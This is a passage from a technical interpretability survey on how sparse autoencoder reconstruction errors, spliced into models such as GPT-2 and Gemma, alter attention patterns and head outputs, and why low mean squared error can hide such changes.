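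$$\hat{r}_i - r_i = \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\,v_j}_{\text{moved attention}} + \underbrace{\sum_j A_{ij}\,\Delta v_j}_{\text{changed values}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\,\Delta v_j}_{\text{interaction}} .$$

Multiplying each of the three parts by $W_O$ and adding the results gives the change in the head output. The identity holds for errors of any size. Huang and colleagues use the same three-way split and obtain the interaction from four outputs, which come from combining each of the two attention patterns with each of the two sets of values. A researcher who has stored the two runs can compute all four without running the model again.

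The moved-attention part can be tiny even when the pattern changes a great deal. Both patterns sum to 1, so the positions that gain weight gain exactly as much as the others lose. Call this amount $T$. Then

$$\sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\,v_j = T\,\big(\bar{v}_{\text{gain}} - \bar{v}_{\text{loss}}\big),$$

where $\bar{v}_{\text{gain}}$ is the average original value over the gaining positions, weighted by how much each gained, and $\bar{v}_{\text{loss}}$ is the corresponding average over the losing ones. If the two averages are close, the output hardly moves.

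In the previous section's example, the two-key head's weights went from (0.88, 0.12) to (0.27, 0.73), so $T$ is 0.61. Suppose both values have length 10. If they differ by a vector of length 0.5, as they might for two occurrences of the same name, the weighted average moves by 0.3, about 3% of its length. If they are at right angles, the same pattern change moves it by 8.7, almost as much as its original length of 8.9. Huang and colleagues point out that, in general, preserving a head's output is a weaker condition than preserving its attention distribution. Conversely, moving only 2% of the attention to a token with a very long value can change the output noticeably.

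For small errors, the interaction shrinks with the square of the error, while the other two parts shrink in proportion to it. An error a tenth as large therefore makes the interaction about a hundredth as large. The interaction is zero if the attention pattern is frozen. It is also zero if every value has the same error, because the changes in the attention weights sum to zero.

Huang and colleagues tested it on larger edits in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced keys only, values only, or both with those of a donor, for eight spans of text in each of 32 prompt pairs. Doing this for six combinations of model, task and layer gave 4,608 runs. They then predicted how far each joint edit would shift the model's preference between answers, using the exact local change in the head outputs and a gradient from the unedited run. Leaving out the interaction between the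 key and value changes made the average prediction error more than nine times as large in every setting. For a retrieval task edited at layer 21 of the larger model, the error was 0.108 without the interaction and 0.008 with it.

They also scaled down the edits in that setting. At a tenth of full strength, an estimate that kept only the interaction's leading term was nearly as accurate as the exact formula, but at full strength its error was 11 times as large. An SAE with small errors might therefore produce little interaction. The four outputs are already available, so this can be measured instead of assumed.

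Zou and colleagues counted the interaction as part of the changed values. Removing the moved-attention part from their 32 heads lowered the share of injections that Qwen3-4B located correctly from 48.3% to 38.8%, while removing the changed values together with the interaction lowered it to 4.4%. The same two removals lowered the share from 83.7% to 74.1% and 13.9%, respectively, in Gemma, and from 69.3% to 67.8% and 54.3% in Llama. Values mattered more than moved attention for this task. However, removing moved attention this way differs slightly from freezing the pattern, which would also remove the interaction.

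### Measuring the distance between two patterns

For a single query row, the KL divergence from the original pattern to the new one is

$$\mathrm{KL}(A_i \,\Vert\, \hat{A}_i) = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,\ln\frac{A_{ij}}{\hat{A}_{ij}} .$$

In the two-key example, the weights to three decimals are (0.881, 0.119) before and (0.269, 0.731) after, so the divergence is

$$0.881\,\ln\frac{0.881}{0.269} + 0.119\,\ln\frac{0.119}{0.731} \approx 1.045 - 0.216 = 0.83 \text{ nats}.$$

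Swapping the two patterns gives 1.01 nats, so a published figure is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the direction. Zou and colleagues use the disturbed pattern as the reference.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute weight changes, which equals the $T$ of the previous derivation:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.269 - 0.881| + |0.731 - 0.119|\big) = 0.61 .$$

A total variation of 0.61 means that 61% of the head's attention moved to a different token. Total variation lies between 0 and 1, while KL has no upper limit and rises steeply when a position that held much of the attention loses almost all of it.

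Neither figure depends on what the tokens are. A head that moves 0.3 of its attention from one comma to another scores the same as a head that moves 0.3 from the right name to the wrong one. Other measures have their own blind spots:

| Measure | What it is useful for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL per query row | Large relative losses at well-attended tokens | Which tokens gained, and whether their values differ |
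| Total variation | The share of attention that moved | Large relative changes at tokens with tiny weights |
| Change of most-attended token | Switches from one target to another | A fall from 0.95 to 0.55; it also counts a trivial move from 0.51 to 0.49 |
| Weight on the first token | Heads that fall idle or stop being idle | Any movement among the other tokens |
| Entropy | Attention that spreads out or sharpens | A clean swap between two tokens |
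| Relative error of the head output | The size of the change passed to later layers | Whether the output turned or only changed length |
| Cosine of the head output | A turn in the output's direction | A change in its length |

Relative error is the length of the change in a head's output divided by the output's original length, so it can be very large for a head whose original output is close to zero. Dividing instead by the length of the whole attention layer's output shows whether the change is large enough to matter.

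Entropy needs particular caution because it does not depend on which token gets which weight. If the weights change from (0.88, 0.12) to (0.12, 0.88), entropy stays the same although the head now attends mainly to the other token. In the two-key example, entropy rises from 0.37 to 0.58 nats, which would suggest a moderately more diffuse pattern rather than a new target.

### Controls for the size of the error

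Any disturbance of the residual stream changes attention somewhat. To find out whether an SAE's errors are unusual, a researcher needs to compare them with other errors of similar size.

A norm-matched random error has the same length as the SAE's error at each token but a uniformly random direction. It is a weak control because a random vector has only a small component along any one direction that an attention head reads. An SAE error can therefore easily change attention more than the control does, even if it is not unusual in any other way.

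Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, proposed a stricter comparison, the covariance-matched error. They draw two random vectors from a normal distribution fitted to the mean and covariance of real activations, subtract one from the other, and scale the difference to the required length. The resulting errors lie mostly in directions in which real activations vary. Using the difference of two unrelated vectors also avoids a flaw in an earlier baseline, which moved each activation towards a random one. That partly erased the original activation and so disturbed the model more than a fair control should.

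Lee and Heimersheim also tried differences between two real activations, and the effects were almost the same. They measured changes in GPT-2 small's next-token predictions over about 2 million tokens. Against these baselines, SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful on average, though the comparison varied by layer. The same controls would work for attention patterns. If an SAE error changes a pattern more than covariance-matched errors do, the shape of the activation space alone can't explain the difference.

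A cosine-matched error also preserves the angle between the original activation and its replacement. Split the reconstruction into a part along $x$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$\hat{x} = a\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert} + b\,w, \qquad w \perp x,\quad \lVert w\rVert = 1 .$$

The control keeps $a$ and $b$ but replaces $w$ with a random unit vector orthogonal to $x$. It has the same length as the SAE reconstruction, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, the same angle to $x$, and the same error length, $\sqrt{(a-\lVert x\rVert)^2+b^2}$. Only the direction of the component orthogonal to $x$ differs. For GPT-2, the construction should start from centred vectors, because layer normalisation first subtracts the mean of the entries.

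The length-only change keeps the original direction but uses the reconstruction's length, $(\lVert\hat{x}\rVert/\lVert x\rVert)\,x$. Layer normalisation undoes this almost exactly, so the seventh layer's attention patterns should barely change; if they change noticeably, the splice is probably in the wrong place. Patterns in later layers may still change, because the seventh layer's output is added to a shorter or longer residual stream vector and so makes up a different share of the total.

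All the random controls draw a new direction at each token, but an SAE's errors may share a component across tokens. This difference matters because shared key errors cancel in GPT-2. A researcher can test for a shared component by shuffling the SAE's errors among the tokens of a passage, which preserves the errors' lengths and average but breaks the link between each error and its token. Every control should use many random draws and compare the same head and query row each time.

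### Where averages mislead

An average over all heads and tokens consists largely of attention rows where the head has little to do, such as those of a name-copying head in a passage without names. Faumi and Sumanathilaka's results show how much information an average can lose. They made 12 pruned versions of GPT-2 by removing 30%, 50% or 70% of either its attention heads or its MLP neurons, chosen at random or by the size of their weights. For each version they tabulated the average entropy, the weight on the first token, and the cosine similarity between each head's attention pattern and the same head's pattern in the unpruned model.

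Their main test used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Previous work had identified 26 heads that carry out this task, including name movers, which attend to the right name and copy it. With 30% of the MLP neurons removed by weight size, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%. Average entropy rose only from 2.01 to 2.19 nats, and average weight on the first token fell only from 0.42 to 0.39. But the damaged residual stream misdirected one of the name movers, although the head itself was intact. It gave 0.65 of its attention to the repeated name (John in this example) and 0.05 to the correct one.

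The average cosine fell to 0.78 after neuron removal. It fell almost as far, to 0.80, when Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of the heads by weight size, which eliminated some heads and left others working. The standard deviation across heads differed much more, at 0.09 after neuron removal and 0.33 after head removal. Averages are therefore not enough to measure the effect of an SAE splice. A researcher should report the distribution over heads and, where a head's function is known, its attention pattern at the tokens where it performs that function. Lee and Heimersheim likewise warn that relying on the mean may oversimplify how a model responds to a disturbance.

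The first token distorts averages in a different way. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) measured GPT-2's attention over 300 sequences of 64 tokens and found that the share on the first token, a marker that opens the text, rises after the early layers and stays high. If a head puts 0.95 of its attention on that token both before and after the splice, total variation can't exceed 0.05, however much the splice rearranges the rest. Recomputing the measures without the first token, with the remaining weights rescaled to sum to 1, reveals these changes.

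Zou and colleagues similarly restricted the pattern to the ten tokens that followed their candidate positions. In Qwen3-4B, this raised the effect of removing the key part from 0.16 to 0.31 nats. But a rescaled figure doesn't show how little attention those tokens receive in total, so it should appear beside the figure for the full pattern. The averages should exclude the first row of every pattern, because its only weight always equals 1. It also helps to splice with and without a reconstruction at the first token, so that one unusual position doesn't determine the result.

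Later heads can also compensate for earlier damage. GPT-2 has backup name movers, which take over when the name movers fail. In a second task, where the model had to complete a year with a later one, Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that a head in the tenth layer gained causal influence in some pruned models as the heads after it failed. They interpreted this as compensation. Good predictions after a splice are therefore weak evidence that the splice preserved the attention patterns. The seventh layer's patterns give the cleanest measurement because they are computed before any later head can compensate.

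A researcher can test for compensation by repeating the splice while holding the later heads' outputs at their original values. If the predictions are worse than with the splice alone, those heads were probably compensating for some of the error. The researcher can also restore one head's original pattern within the spliced run and measure how much the predictions recover. If the head's pattern had changed a lot but restoring it has no effect, the tokens it attends to may have similar value vectors, or another head may already be performing the same function.

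## What have splicing experiments found?

No published study appears to have made the full measurement described in the previous section, which involves splicing an SAE's reconstructions into the residual stream and reporting how far each head's attention pattern and output move. Most researchers who splice SAEs compare only the model's predictions with and without the splice. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), a framework for certifying that an SAE is faithful to its model, also uses the spliced model's output distribution.

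The existing evidence comes from experiments that each lack part of the measurement. The table ranks them by how directly they bear on attention:

| What the researchers changed | What they measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE feature, removed from the residual stream | Attention in a head of the next layer | The SAE's own error |
| One head's queries and keys, rebuilt by SAEs | That head's pattern on a few prompts | Errors that start in the residual stream |
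| One head's key input, replaced by a crude approximation | Attention to selected tokens | An SAE |
| Stored keys, rounded to save memory | Attention in many heads of six models | An SAE, and errors in the queries |
| The whole residual stream, rebuilt by an SAE | The model's predictions | Any measurement of attention |

Research began with the full splice, which makes the right change but measures it only at the model's output.

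### Splices judged by the model's predictions

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee spliced SAE reconstructions into GPT-2 small. Joseph Bloom had trained the SAEs on the residual stream, with 32 times as many features as the stream has dimensions. Gurnee ran 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 2 million tokens. He intervened on one layer at a time, replacing the activations at all positions either with their reconstructions or with random points as far from the originals as the reconstructions were.

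Measured by KL divergence from the original predictions, SAE reconstructions changed the next-token predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same norm, depending on the layer. A few extreme tokens did not explain the difference, because the whole distribution of KL divergences had shifted. The tendency of SAEs to return vectors that are too short did not explain it either.

Gurnee found a smaller gap for SAEs trained on the concatenated outputs of a layer's heads, where the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. He had expected this, because such an SAE replaces much less of the residual stream.

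The gap might have been larger because SAE errors at different positions reinforce one another, while independent random errors do not. To test this, Gurnee altered only the token at position 32 and followed the predictions there and over the next 16 tokens. Both kinds of error now did less damage, but the SAE's error still had more than twice the effect of the random error at positions 32 and 33, except at position 33 when the splice was at the last layer. The gap also persisted at later positions.

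In this test, an error at position 32 can reach position 33 only through attention, because layer normalisation and MLP layers process each position separately. SAE errors must therefore do more damage than random error vectors of the same length after passing through attention layers.

Gurnee recorded only predictions, so the test does not show whether, or how much, the attention patterns changed. In the first attention layer after the splice, position 33 still has its original query, but the key and value it reads from position 32 are both wrong. The wrong value would pass the error to position 33 even if every attention pattern were frozen. From the next attention layer onward, the residual stream at position 33 is also wrong, so its queries change too.

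The main objection to the experiment was that its control used uniformly random errors, which mostly miss the directions that the model uses. Lee and Heimersheim note that Gurnee raised this problem himself. In GPT-2, Heimersheim and Mendel's *Interim research report* found that changes in uniformly random directions had much less effect than changes in directions drawn to match the mean and covariance of real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that the model was more sensitive to changes towards activations it generates itself than to changes in random directions.

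Another objection was that an SAE's errors might do more damage than random noise because the SAE has learned the right directions. An SAE that finds the right features but misjudges how active they are, or one that leaves features out, makes errors along the directions that later layers read. Both explanations would also apply to attention heads. Gurnee thought the full explanation was more complicated. If misjudged activations were the cause, SAE errors should nearly always be worse than random ones, but in his single-token tests many were about as harmful as random errors while others were far worse.

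Lee and Heimersheim repeated the experiment and confirmed the gap between SAE errors and uniformly random errors. Most of the gap disappeared when they compared SAE errors with the covariance-matched errors described earlier. At the layer they studied most closely, SAEs of varying sparsity had nearly the same effect as covariance-matched errors. This weakens the case that SAEs fail in some peculiar way, but splicing in an SAE may still change attention patterns, since covariance-matched errors may change them too.

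Lee and Heimersheim also lengthened the errors step by step. The predictions hardly changed at first, then diverged roughly in proportion to the error's length. *Activation plateaus* attributes the initial stability to the MLP layers, because it persisted when the researchers froze the attention outputs but disappeared when they froze the MLP outputs. The MLP layers may therefore keep predictions stable by reducing the effects of changed attention.

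Researchers train end-to-end SAEs to preserve the model's predictions. These SAEs generally have large reconstruction errors but change the predictions little. Lee and Heimersheim point out that a model spliced with such an SAE may reach its predictions by a different computational path. Some of its attention heads could then attend to different tokens than in the original model.

Splicing experiments in other models have given conflicting results about where reconstruction errors do the most harm. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that in Gemma 2, residual-stream SAEs consistently raise the model's loss more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs. But *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in Qwen3-1.7B, residual-stream SAEs preserved the model's performance better than attention SAEs.

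Reconstruction error isn't a reliable guide even to how much a splice changes the model's predictions. *ReSAE* (2026) reports a splice at four layers of Pythia-1.4B in which each SAE took the original activation as input. A new kind of SAE explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level, yet preserved the predictions better. With 320 active features, the loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 in the unaltered model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Their fraction of variance unexplained lay between those of two simplified MLPs built from the model's own neurons, but they changed the predictions substantially more than any of the neuron-based versions.

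### What happens when the error is removed

In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues investigated what reconstruction errors contribute to a task. They gave Gemma-2 2B prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls", not the nearer "assistants". They kept the SAE features and replaced the errors with their average over the dataset. The score is 1 if the altered model prefers the correct verb as strongly as the original does, and 0 if it does no better than when the whole circuit is replaced with its average.

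Removing the residual-stream errors did much more harm than removing the errors of SAEs on attention and MLP outputs. Averaging the residual-stream errors at the last token in all but the final two layers lowered the score to 0.13. Restoring the original activations of the 25 most important features in layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. The errors in earlier layers had therefore helped the model compute features that the SAEs could represent in later layers.

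Some of this damage may have passed through attention. In the circuit the researchers started from, attention brings information about the subject to the last token at layer 16. Removing the last token's errors in earlier layers could distort the query it uses to attend to the subject, but not the subject's key, because the residual stream at the subject's position was unchanged.

But the damage could also arise later, in the MLP layers that process the information once it arrives, and restoring features at layers 18 and 19 would repair either kind of damage. Removing errors from eight consecutive layers at a time did the most harm at layers 11 to 18, a range that includes layers before and after layer 16. The researchers did not record attention patterns, so the experiment cannot distinguish a misdirected query from a later failure.

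Transferring only the SAE errors from a prompt with the opposite subject number pushed the model towards the other verb form. The errors therefore held information about the prompt, which supports the idea that they contain meaningful directions. A commenter on the post suggested splitting the error into a part that is linearly predictable from the activation and a remainder. If only the remainder mattered, the reconstruction might be harmful simply because it puts the model into an unfamiliar state. Kutsyk and Hua thought this plausible but hard to reconcile with the transfer result.

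Faumi and Sumanathilaka report SAE errors alongside attention similarity for pruned GPT-2, but they used the SAE only for measurement and never replaced the residual stream with its reconstruction. After they removed 30% of the MLP neurons by weight size, an SAE trained on the intact model had a relative reconstruction error of 155.87 in layer 1, more than 350 times the error before pruning. Pruning caused both the large SAE error and the misdirected attention, so the correlation between them doesn't show how splicing in the reconstruction would affect attention.

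### Patterns computed from altered queries and keys

Liu and Deng measured attention after removing single SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models. They first used the weights to find features that should matter to a head in the next layer. A "query specialist" would give more than 95% of its simulated attention to ten features. A "key hub" would receive an average of more than 25% of the attention from its ten strongest queries.

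They then removed each chosen feature on the prompt where it was most active. For comparison, they also removed an ordinary feature active at the same token, with a decoder direction of the same length. They tested 35 sets of up to 100 such pairs. Depending on the set, removing the median query specialist changed the head's attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing its partner. For key hubs, the ratio ranged from 9 to 37.

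Removing a feature changes the stream in the same way as an SAE that fails to represent it, so the experiment shows that one missing feature can redirect a head's attention. But these ratios can't predict the effect of a typical SAE error, because Liu and Deng chose features expected to affect a particular head and tested them where they were most active. They also matched the lengths of the decoder directions but not the feature activations, so the vector they removed may have been much longer for the chosen feature than for the feature it was paired with. They found that each feature had a specialised role in only a few heads, which suggests that omitting one would leave most heads nearly unchanged.

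In *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, a two-week project, Farrell trained SAEs on the query and key vectors of individual heads and recomputed attention from the reconstructions, so the patterns reflected the SAEs' errors. This is easier than preserving attention through a residual-stream splice, because each SAE needs to represent only the 64 numbers that the head uses. The queries and keys also have separate errors instead of a shared one.

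In a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs, SAE reconstruction preserved the attention patterns well. One test used the prompt "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", in which "Dursley" begins with the tokens "D" and "urs". An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, so at the final "D" it should attend to "urs". The model predicted "urs" with probability 0.89 using the original pattern and 0.88 using the reconstructed one.

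On the same prompt, reconstruction disrupted an induction head in GPT-2 small, cutting the share of its attention on "urs" from 0.63 to 0.13. Lowering the attention score of "urs" by about 2.4 relative to the rest of the row would cause the same drop.

Yet the head's query SAE scored well on the usual measure, with a recovered loss of 97.6%, where 100% means that the reconstruction does not increase the model's loss. The altered model also still repeated sequences of random tokens very well. Farrell notes that GPT-2 has several induction heads, so the others may have compensated for the damaged one.

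Farrell concludes that query and key features can reproduce attention patterns well, but the results support this more strongly for the two-layer model than for this GPT-2 head. Another GPT-2 head, which attends to the previous token, did keep its pattern, even though SAEs were hard to train for it. These comparisons use a handful of prompts and are mostly visual. Farrell suggested training the SAEs to match the attention pattern instead of the loss, which other researchers have since tried.

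Farrell's most informative test measured which features of a key mattered. In the two-layer model, about 90 features were active in a typical key, including one that marked tokens following "D". Removing that feature cut the probability of "urs" from 0.88 to 0.008, while removing all the others cut it only to 0.78. This suggests that whether a reconstruction preserves this head's behaviour depends more on whether it keeps that feature than on how many of the others it gets right.

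*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports a similar result with a method that breaks a model's weights into components. For one induction head, editing a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow names removed the induction pattern entirely.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) includes a rare measurement of how attention changes when only the key input is approximated. The researchers studied a GPT-2 head that lowers the probability of words already in the text, using passages where the head was most useful. They kept only the component of the head's key input along a fixed embedding of the token. Average attention to the selected tokens was 0.21 before the approximation. The median change was −0.09, and in a quarter of cases attention fell by at least 0.19.

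A better approximation, taken from a run in which each token could attend only to itself and the opening marker, reduced the median change to −0.06. Both approximations discard nearly all the surrounding context, so their errors are probably much larger than those of a good SAE. But they show that damage to keys alone can make a head lose a substantial part of its attention.

### Evidence from rounded keys

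Research on memory use provides larger samples of attention measurements. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. To save memory, engineers round the stored numbers to a few bits, which is called quantisation. Unlike SAE errors, the resulting errors arise inside each head after the key projection, and the new token's query is usually exact. They can show which key errors a head tolerates, but not how often an SAE causes harmful ones.

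*HeadQ* (Ruiz Williams, 2026) compared several rounding methods in six models, from GPT-2 small to Mistral 7B. It tested which of two error measures better ranked the damage to attention, measured as the KL divergence between the original and altered patterns. The first was the mean squared error of the keys, and the second was the attention-weighted variance of the score errors. As shown earlier, this variance is about twice the KL divergence when score changes are small.

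In five of the models, the score-based measure had a rank correlation of at least 0.99 with the attention damage, while the correlation for key MSE was between 0.30 and 0.38. In Pythia-160M, the correlations were 0.70 for the score-based measure and 0.03 for key MSE. Rounding in that model often changed which token received the most attention in sharply focused rows, and the small-change formula was no longer accurate.

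A comparison of two methods that both used an average of 3 bits shows how badly MSE can mislead. One aimed to reduce key MSE and the other to preserve scores:

| Model | Method | Key MSE | Attention KL | Head-output MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Reduce key MSE | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.0035 |
| GPT-2 small | Preserve scores | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Reduce key MSE | 0.082 | 0.404 | 0.0064 |
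| Qwen2-0.5B | Preserve scores | 0.137 | 0.052 | 0.0022 |

In Qwen2, the method with the lower key error changed attention almost eight times as much.

Ruiz Williams also repaired the keys selectively. For each head, he found a few directions that captured most of the variation in its queries and stored a correction for the key error along them. Pooled over the six models, correcting four directions removed only 6% of the squared key error but 81% of the attention divergence. Correcting just one of these directions removed about 1% of the squared error and nearly half the divergence, whereas correcting one random direction removed about as much error but raised the divergence by half. Most of the error that disrupted attention therefore lay in the few directions along which the queries varied most.

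A further test on GPT-2 added errors of equal size but different directions to the stored keys. Errors along the current query changed the model's next-token predictions at least ten times as much as random errors did. A separate test on values, with errors arranged to survive the weighted average, found about a fiftyfold difference. These tests do not show whether keys or values are more fragile, because the key and value errors were not matched in size. The study also used short texts and reported the rank correlations without confidence intervals.

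Other work on quantisation supports the importance of an error's direction. *Dual-QK* (2026) reports that a key coordinate with a modest reconstruction error can still contribute heavily to the score error if queries tend to be large in that coordinate. *Output-Aware Rotation for INT2 KV-Cache Quantization* (2026) splits the attention output error exactly into a part caused by the keys and a part caused by the values. It finds that the treatment that best preserves the stored numbers may not best preserve the output.

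Rounding can also bias attention in a consistent direction. *Quantized Keys Steal Attention* (2026) found that rounded keys in video-generation models attracted more attention than they should, at the expense of unrounded ones. The earlier example with 200 small keys showed how score errors that average to zero can cause this bias. In an SAE splice every key has an error, so the same effect would shift attention toward the tokens whose scores fluctuate most.

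*D-Quant* (2026) reports that keys are more fragile than values, and its method gives them more memory. The paper attributes this partly to the exponential in the softmax amplifying score errors, but the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so it cannot amplify them. Any amplification must come from the dot product with the query. Scale may also contribute. In Llama 3.3 70B, *Quantize What Counts* (2025) found consistently larger singular values in the key matrices than in the value matrices, so the keys contain larger variations. Rounding both to the same number of bits can therefore leave a larger absolute error in the keys, even if a head is no more sensitive to key errors of a given size.

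## Why can a low mean squared error hide changed head behaviour?

Ruiz Williams's results with rounded keys showed that a lower mean squared error can accompany a larger change in attention. SAE training also minimises mean squared error, and a short calculation shows why attention can change a lot even when this error is low.

### One direction among 768

Take the error $\delta_j$ that a head in GPT-2 small receives at each key position. Let $\mu$ be its average over tokens and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix, from which one can compute the variance of the error along any direction. The MSE at the head's input is then

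$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \lVert\mu\rVert^2 .$$

The average error $\mu$ is the same at every key, so the softmax cancels its effect on the key side. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, is the sum of the error variances along any 768 orthogonal directions. It weights every direction equally, as does an MSE computed before layer normalisation.

For a fixed query, a key error changes the score by $-g_i\cdot\delta_j$. The variance of that change is

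$$\operatorname{Var}(g_i\cdot\delta_j) = g_i^\top\Sigma\,g_i = \lVert g_i\rVert^2\,\sigma_g^2 ,$$

where $\lVert g_i\rVert$ is the score gain and $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of the error along the direction of $g_i$. That variance is only one of the 768 terms in the trace. If the error is spread evenly, it is 1/768 of the total, but it can be anything from zero to the whole of $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ without changing the MSE.

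Two invented dictionaries show the difference. Both have an average error of zero and an MSE of 2.25, about 0.3% of the squared length of the head's input, and the score gain is 1:

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error along $g_i$ | 0.003 | 0.900 |
| Squared error in the other 767 directions | 2.247 | 1.350 |
| MSE | 2.250 | 2.250 |
| Standard deviation of the score error | 0.05 | 0.95 |

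Suppose the query is exact and two keys have scores of 4 and 2, with independent, normally distributed errors. Dictionary B reverses their order about 7% of the time, while Dictionary A practically never does, since a reversal would take an error of 26 standard deviations. If B's error in the other 767 directions were cut from 1.35 to 0.9, its MSE would be 20% lower than A's, but its score errors would be just as large as before.

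A head has many queries, each with its own $g_i$. If the key errors are independent of the queries, the average variance of the score error is

$$\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma\,G), \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[g_i g_i^\top\big].$$

MSE replaces $G$ with the identity matrix, as if the queries were equally sensitive to errors in every direction. Real heads seem far more selective. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that, on a name-completion task, the features relevant to most GPT-2 heads occupied only a few dimensions.

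In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) tested the effect of changing only how errors are weighted. He compressed each of GPT-2's final-layer vectors to 32 numbers, then had the model predict from the reconstructed vectors. The intact model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 29.3. It rose to 362 when he trained the compressor on plain squared error, but only to 184 when he weighted errors by their effect on the predicted probabilities.

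The right weighting depends on which part of the model uses the vector. At layer 6, Quemy kept 64 directions and let the remaining layers run. Keeping the directions that most affect the model's output layer gave a perplexity of 264, compared with 130 for those with the most variance. He attributes this to layers 7 to 11 amplifying directions that the output layer would ignore. By the same reasoning, a weighting suited to predictions may not suit an attention head.

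### Why training might leave error where a head reads

The algebra shows that an SAE's error can be concentrated in the directions that affect a head, but not that it is. One hypothesis is that training causes this concentration, because reconstructing a low-variance feature reduces MSE only slightly.

Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, with an activation of 3. Leaving it out adds about $9/1000 = 0.009$ to the MSE, or 0.4% of the 2.25 in the example. An SAE with limited capacity could lower the MSE more by representing a common feature more precisely. If that reduced the squared error by 0.1 on every fifth token, the MSE would fall by 0.02. But if the rare feature lies along $g_i$ and the score gain is 1, omitting it lowers the key's score by 3 whenever the feature is active. In the earlier two-key example, a change of that size in the score gap was enough to switch the head's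 attention to the other token.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about predictions in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They suggest that an SAE may waste capacity by splitting features into ever finer versions instead of learning the ones the model needs. They trained some SAEs to minimise MSE and others to minimise the change in the model's predictions, all on the residual stream of GPT-2 small just before the seventh attention layer. With equal numbers of active features, the second group raised the model's loss by less than 45% as much as the first.

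Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that much of this gap is easy to close. He trained SAEs on MSE, then for the last 25 million tokens added a loss term for the change in the model's predictions. This reduced the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE by 20–50%. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of that benefit. MSE training therefore seems to leave a small, systematic error that affects the model more than its size would suggest. It is unknown whether attention is the reason.

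Quemy also added vectors of equal length to GPT-2's final-layer activations in different directions. The eight directions with the most variance moved the predictions by 0.12 nats on average, eight random directions by 0.56, and the eight to which the predictions were most sensitive by 6.0. At least at that layer, a direction's variance was a poor guide to how much it affected the predictions.

Other findings limit the hypothesis. When Gao and colleagues held sparsity fixed and varied only the size of their SAEs, the change in the model's predictions fell with MSE, following a clean power law. This relationship broke down when they changed the number of active features after training. For a given MSE, TopK SAEs also preserved predictions better than other types. MSE can therefore rank SAEs of one type at one sparsity level reasonably well, but it can mislead in comparisons between types.

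*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that GPT-2's sensitivity to disturbances, averaged over tokens, was roughly uniform across all 768 dimensions. The directions that matter may therefore depend on the head and the token, rather than forming a fixed set that SAEs neglect everywhere. None of these experiments measured how much SAE error lies along the directions that a head's queries read.

### What the error consists of

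*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found considerable structure in SAE error. A linear function of the activation predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm, in tests on about 247,000 activations with published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Across SAEs, the predictable share ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the squared norm.

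The predictable half of the error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation. It would point along the activation if it came only from SAEs returning vectors that are too short, so it must have another cause as well. Engels and colleagues conclude that there are large subspaces the SAEs mostly fail to learn.

A linearly predictable error acts like a change to an attention head's weights. If the error for an activation $x$ is $e = Bx$ for some matrix $B$, the reconstruction is $(I - B)x$. Leaving normalisation aside, the head then computes its keys as though its key matrix were $W_K(I-B)$. Tokens with similar activations get similar errors, so the head could consistently attend too little to one kind of token. This is an inference from the algebra, and it requires the errors to change the keys' dot products with the queries.

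The remainder, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, appears to contain fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn. They trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE. The new SAEs left about 59% of the variance unexplained for the remainder and 54% for the linear part, and the features from the remainder were slightly harder to interpret. When SAEs grew but the number of active features was fixed, the remainder stayed about the same size in the middle layers. A better method of choosing the feature activations reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely affected the remainder.

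One proposed explanation is that the linear part of the error consists largely of features the SAE has not learned, while the SAE introduces most of the rest by inaccurately estimating the features it has learned. If so, a larger dictionary might restore a missing feature that a head depends on, but it would not correct the inaccurate estimates.

Engels and colleagues also added each part of the error back to a spliced reconstruction. Each part lowered the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, so on this coarse split the size of an error was a fair guide to its effect. But each part covers many directions, and the loss is an average over many tokens, so one head could still be unusually sensitive to a small component of either part.

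### Less variance explained, better predictions

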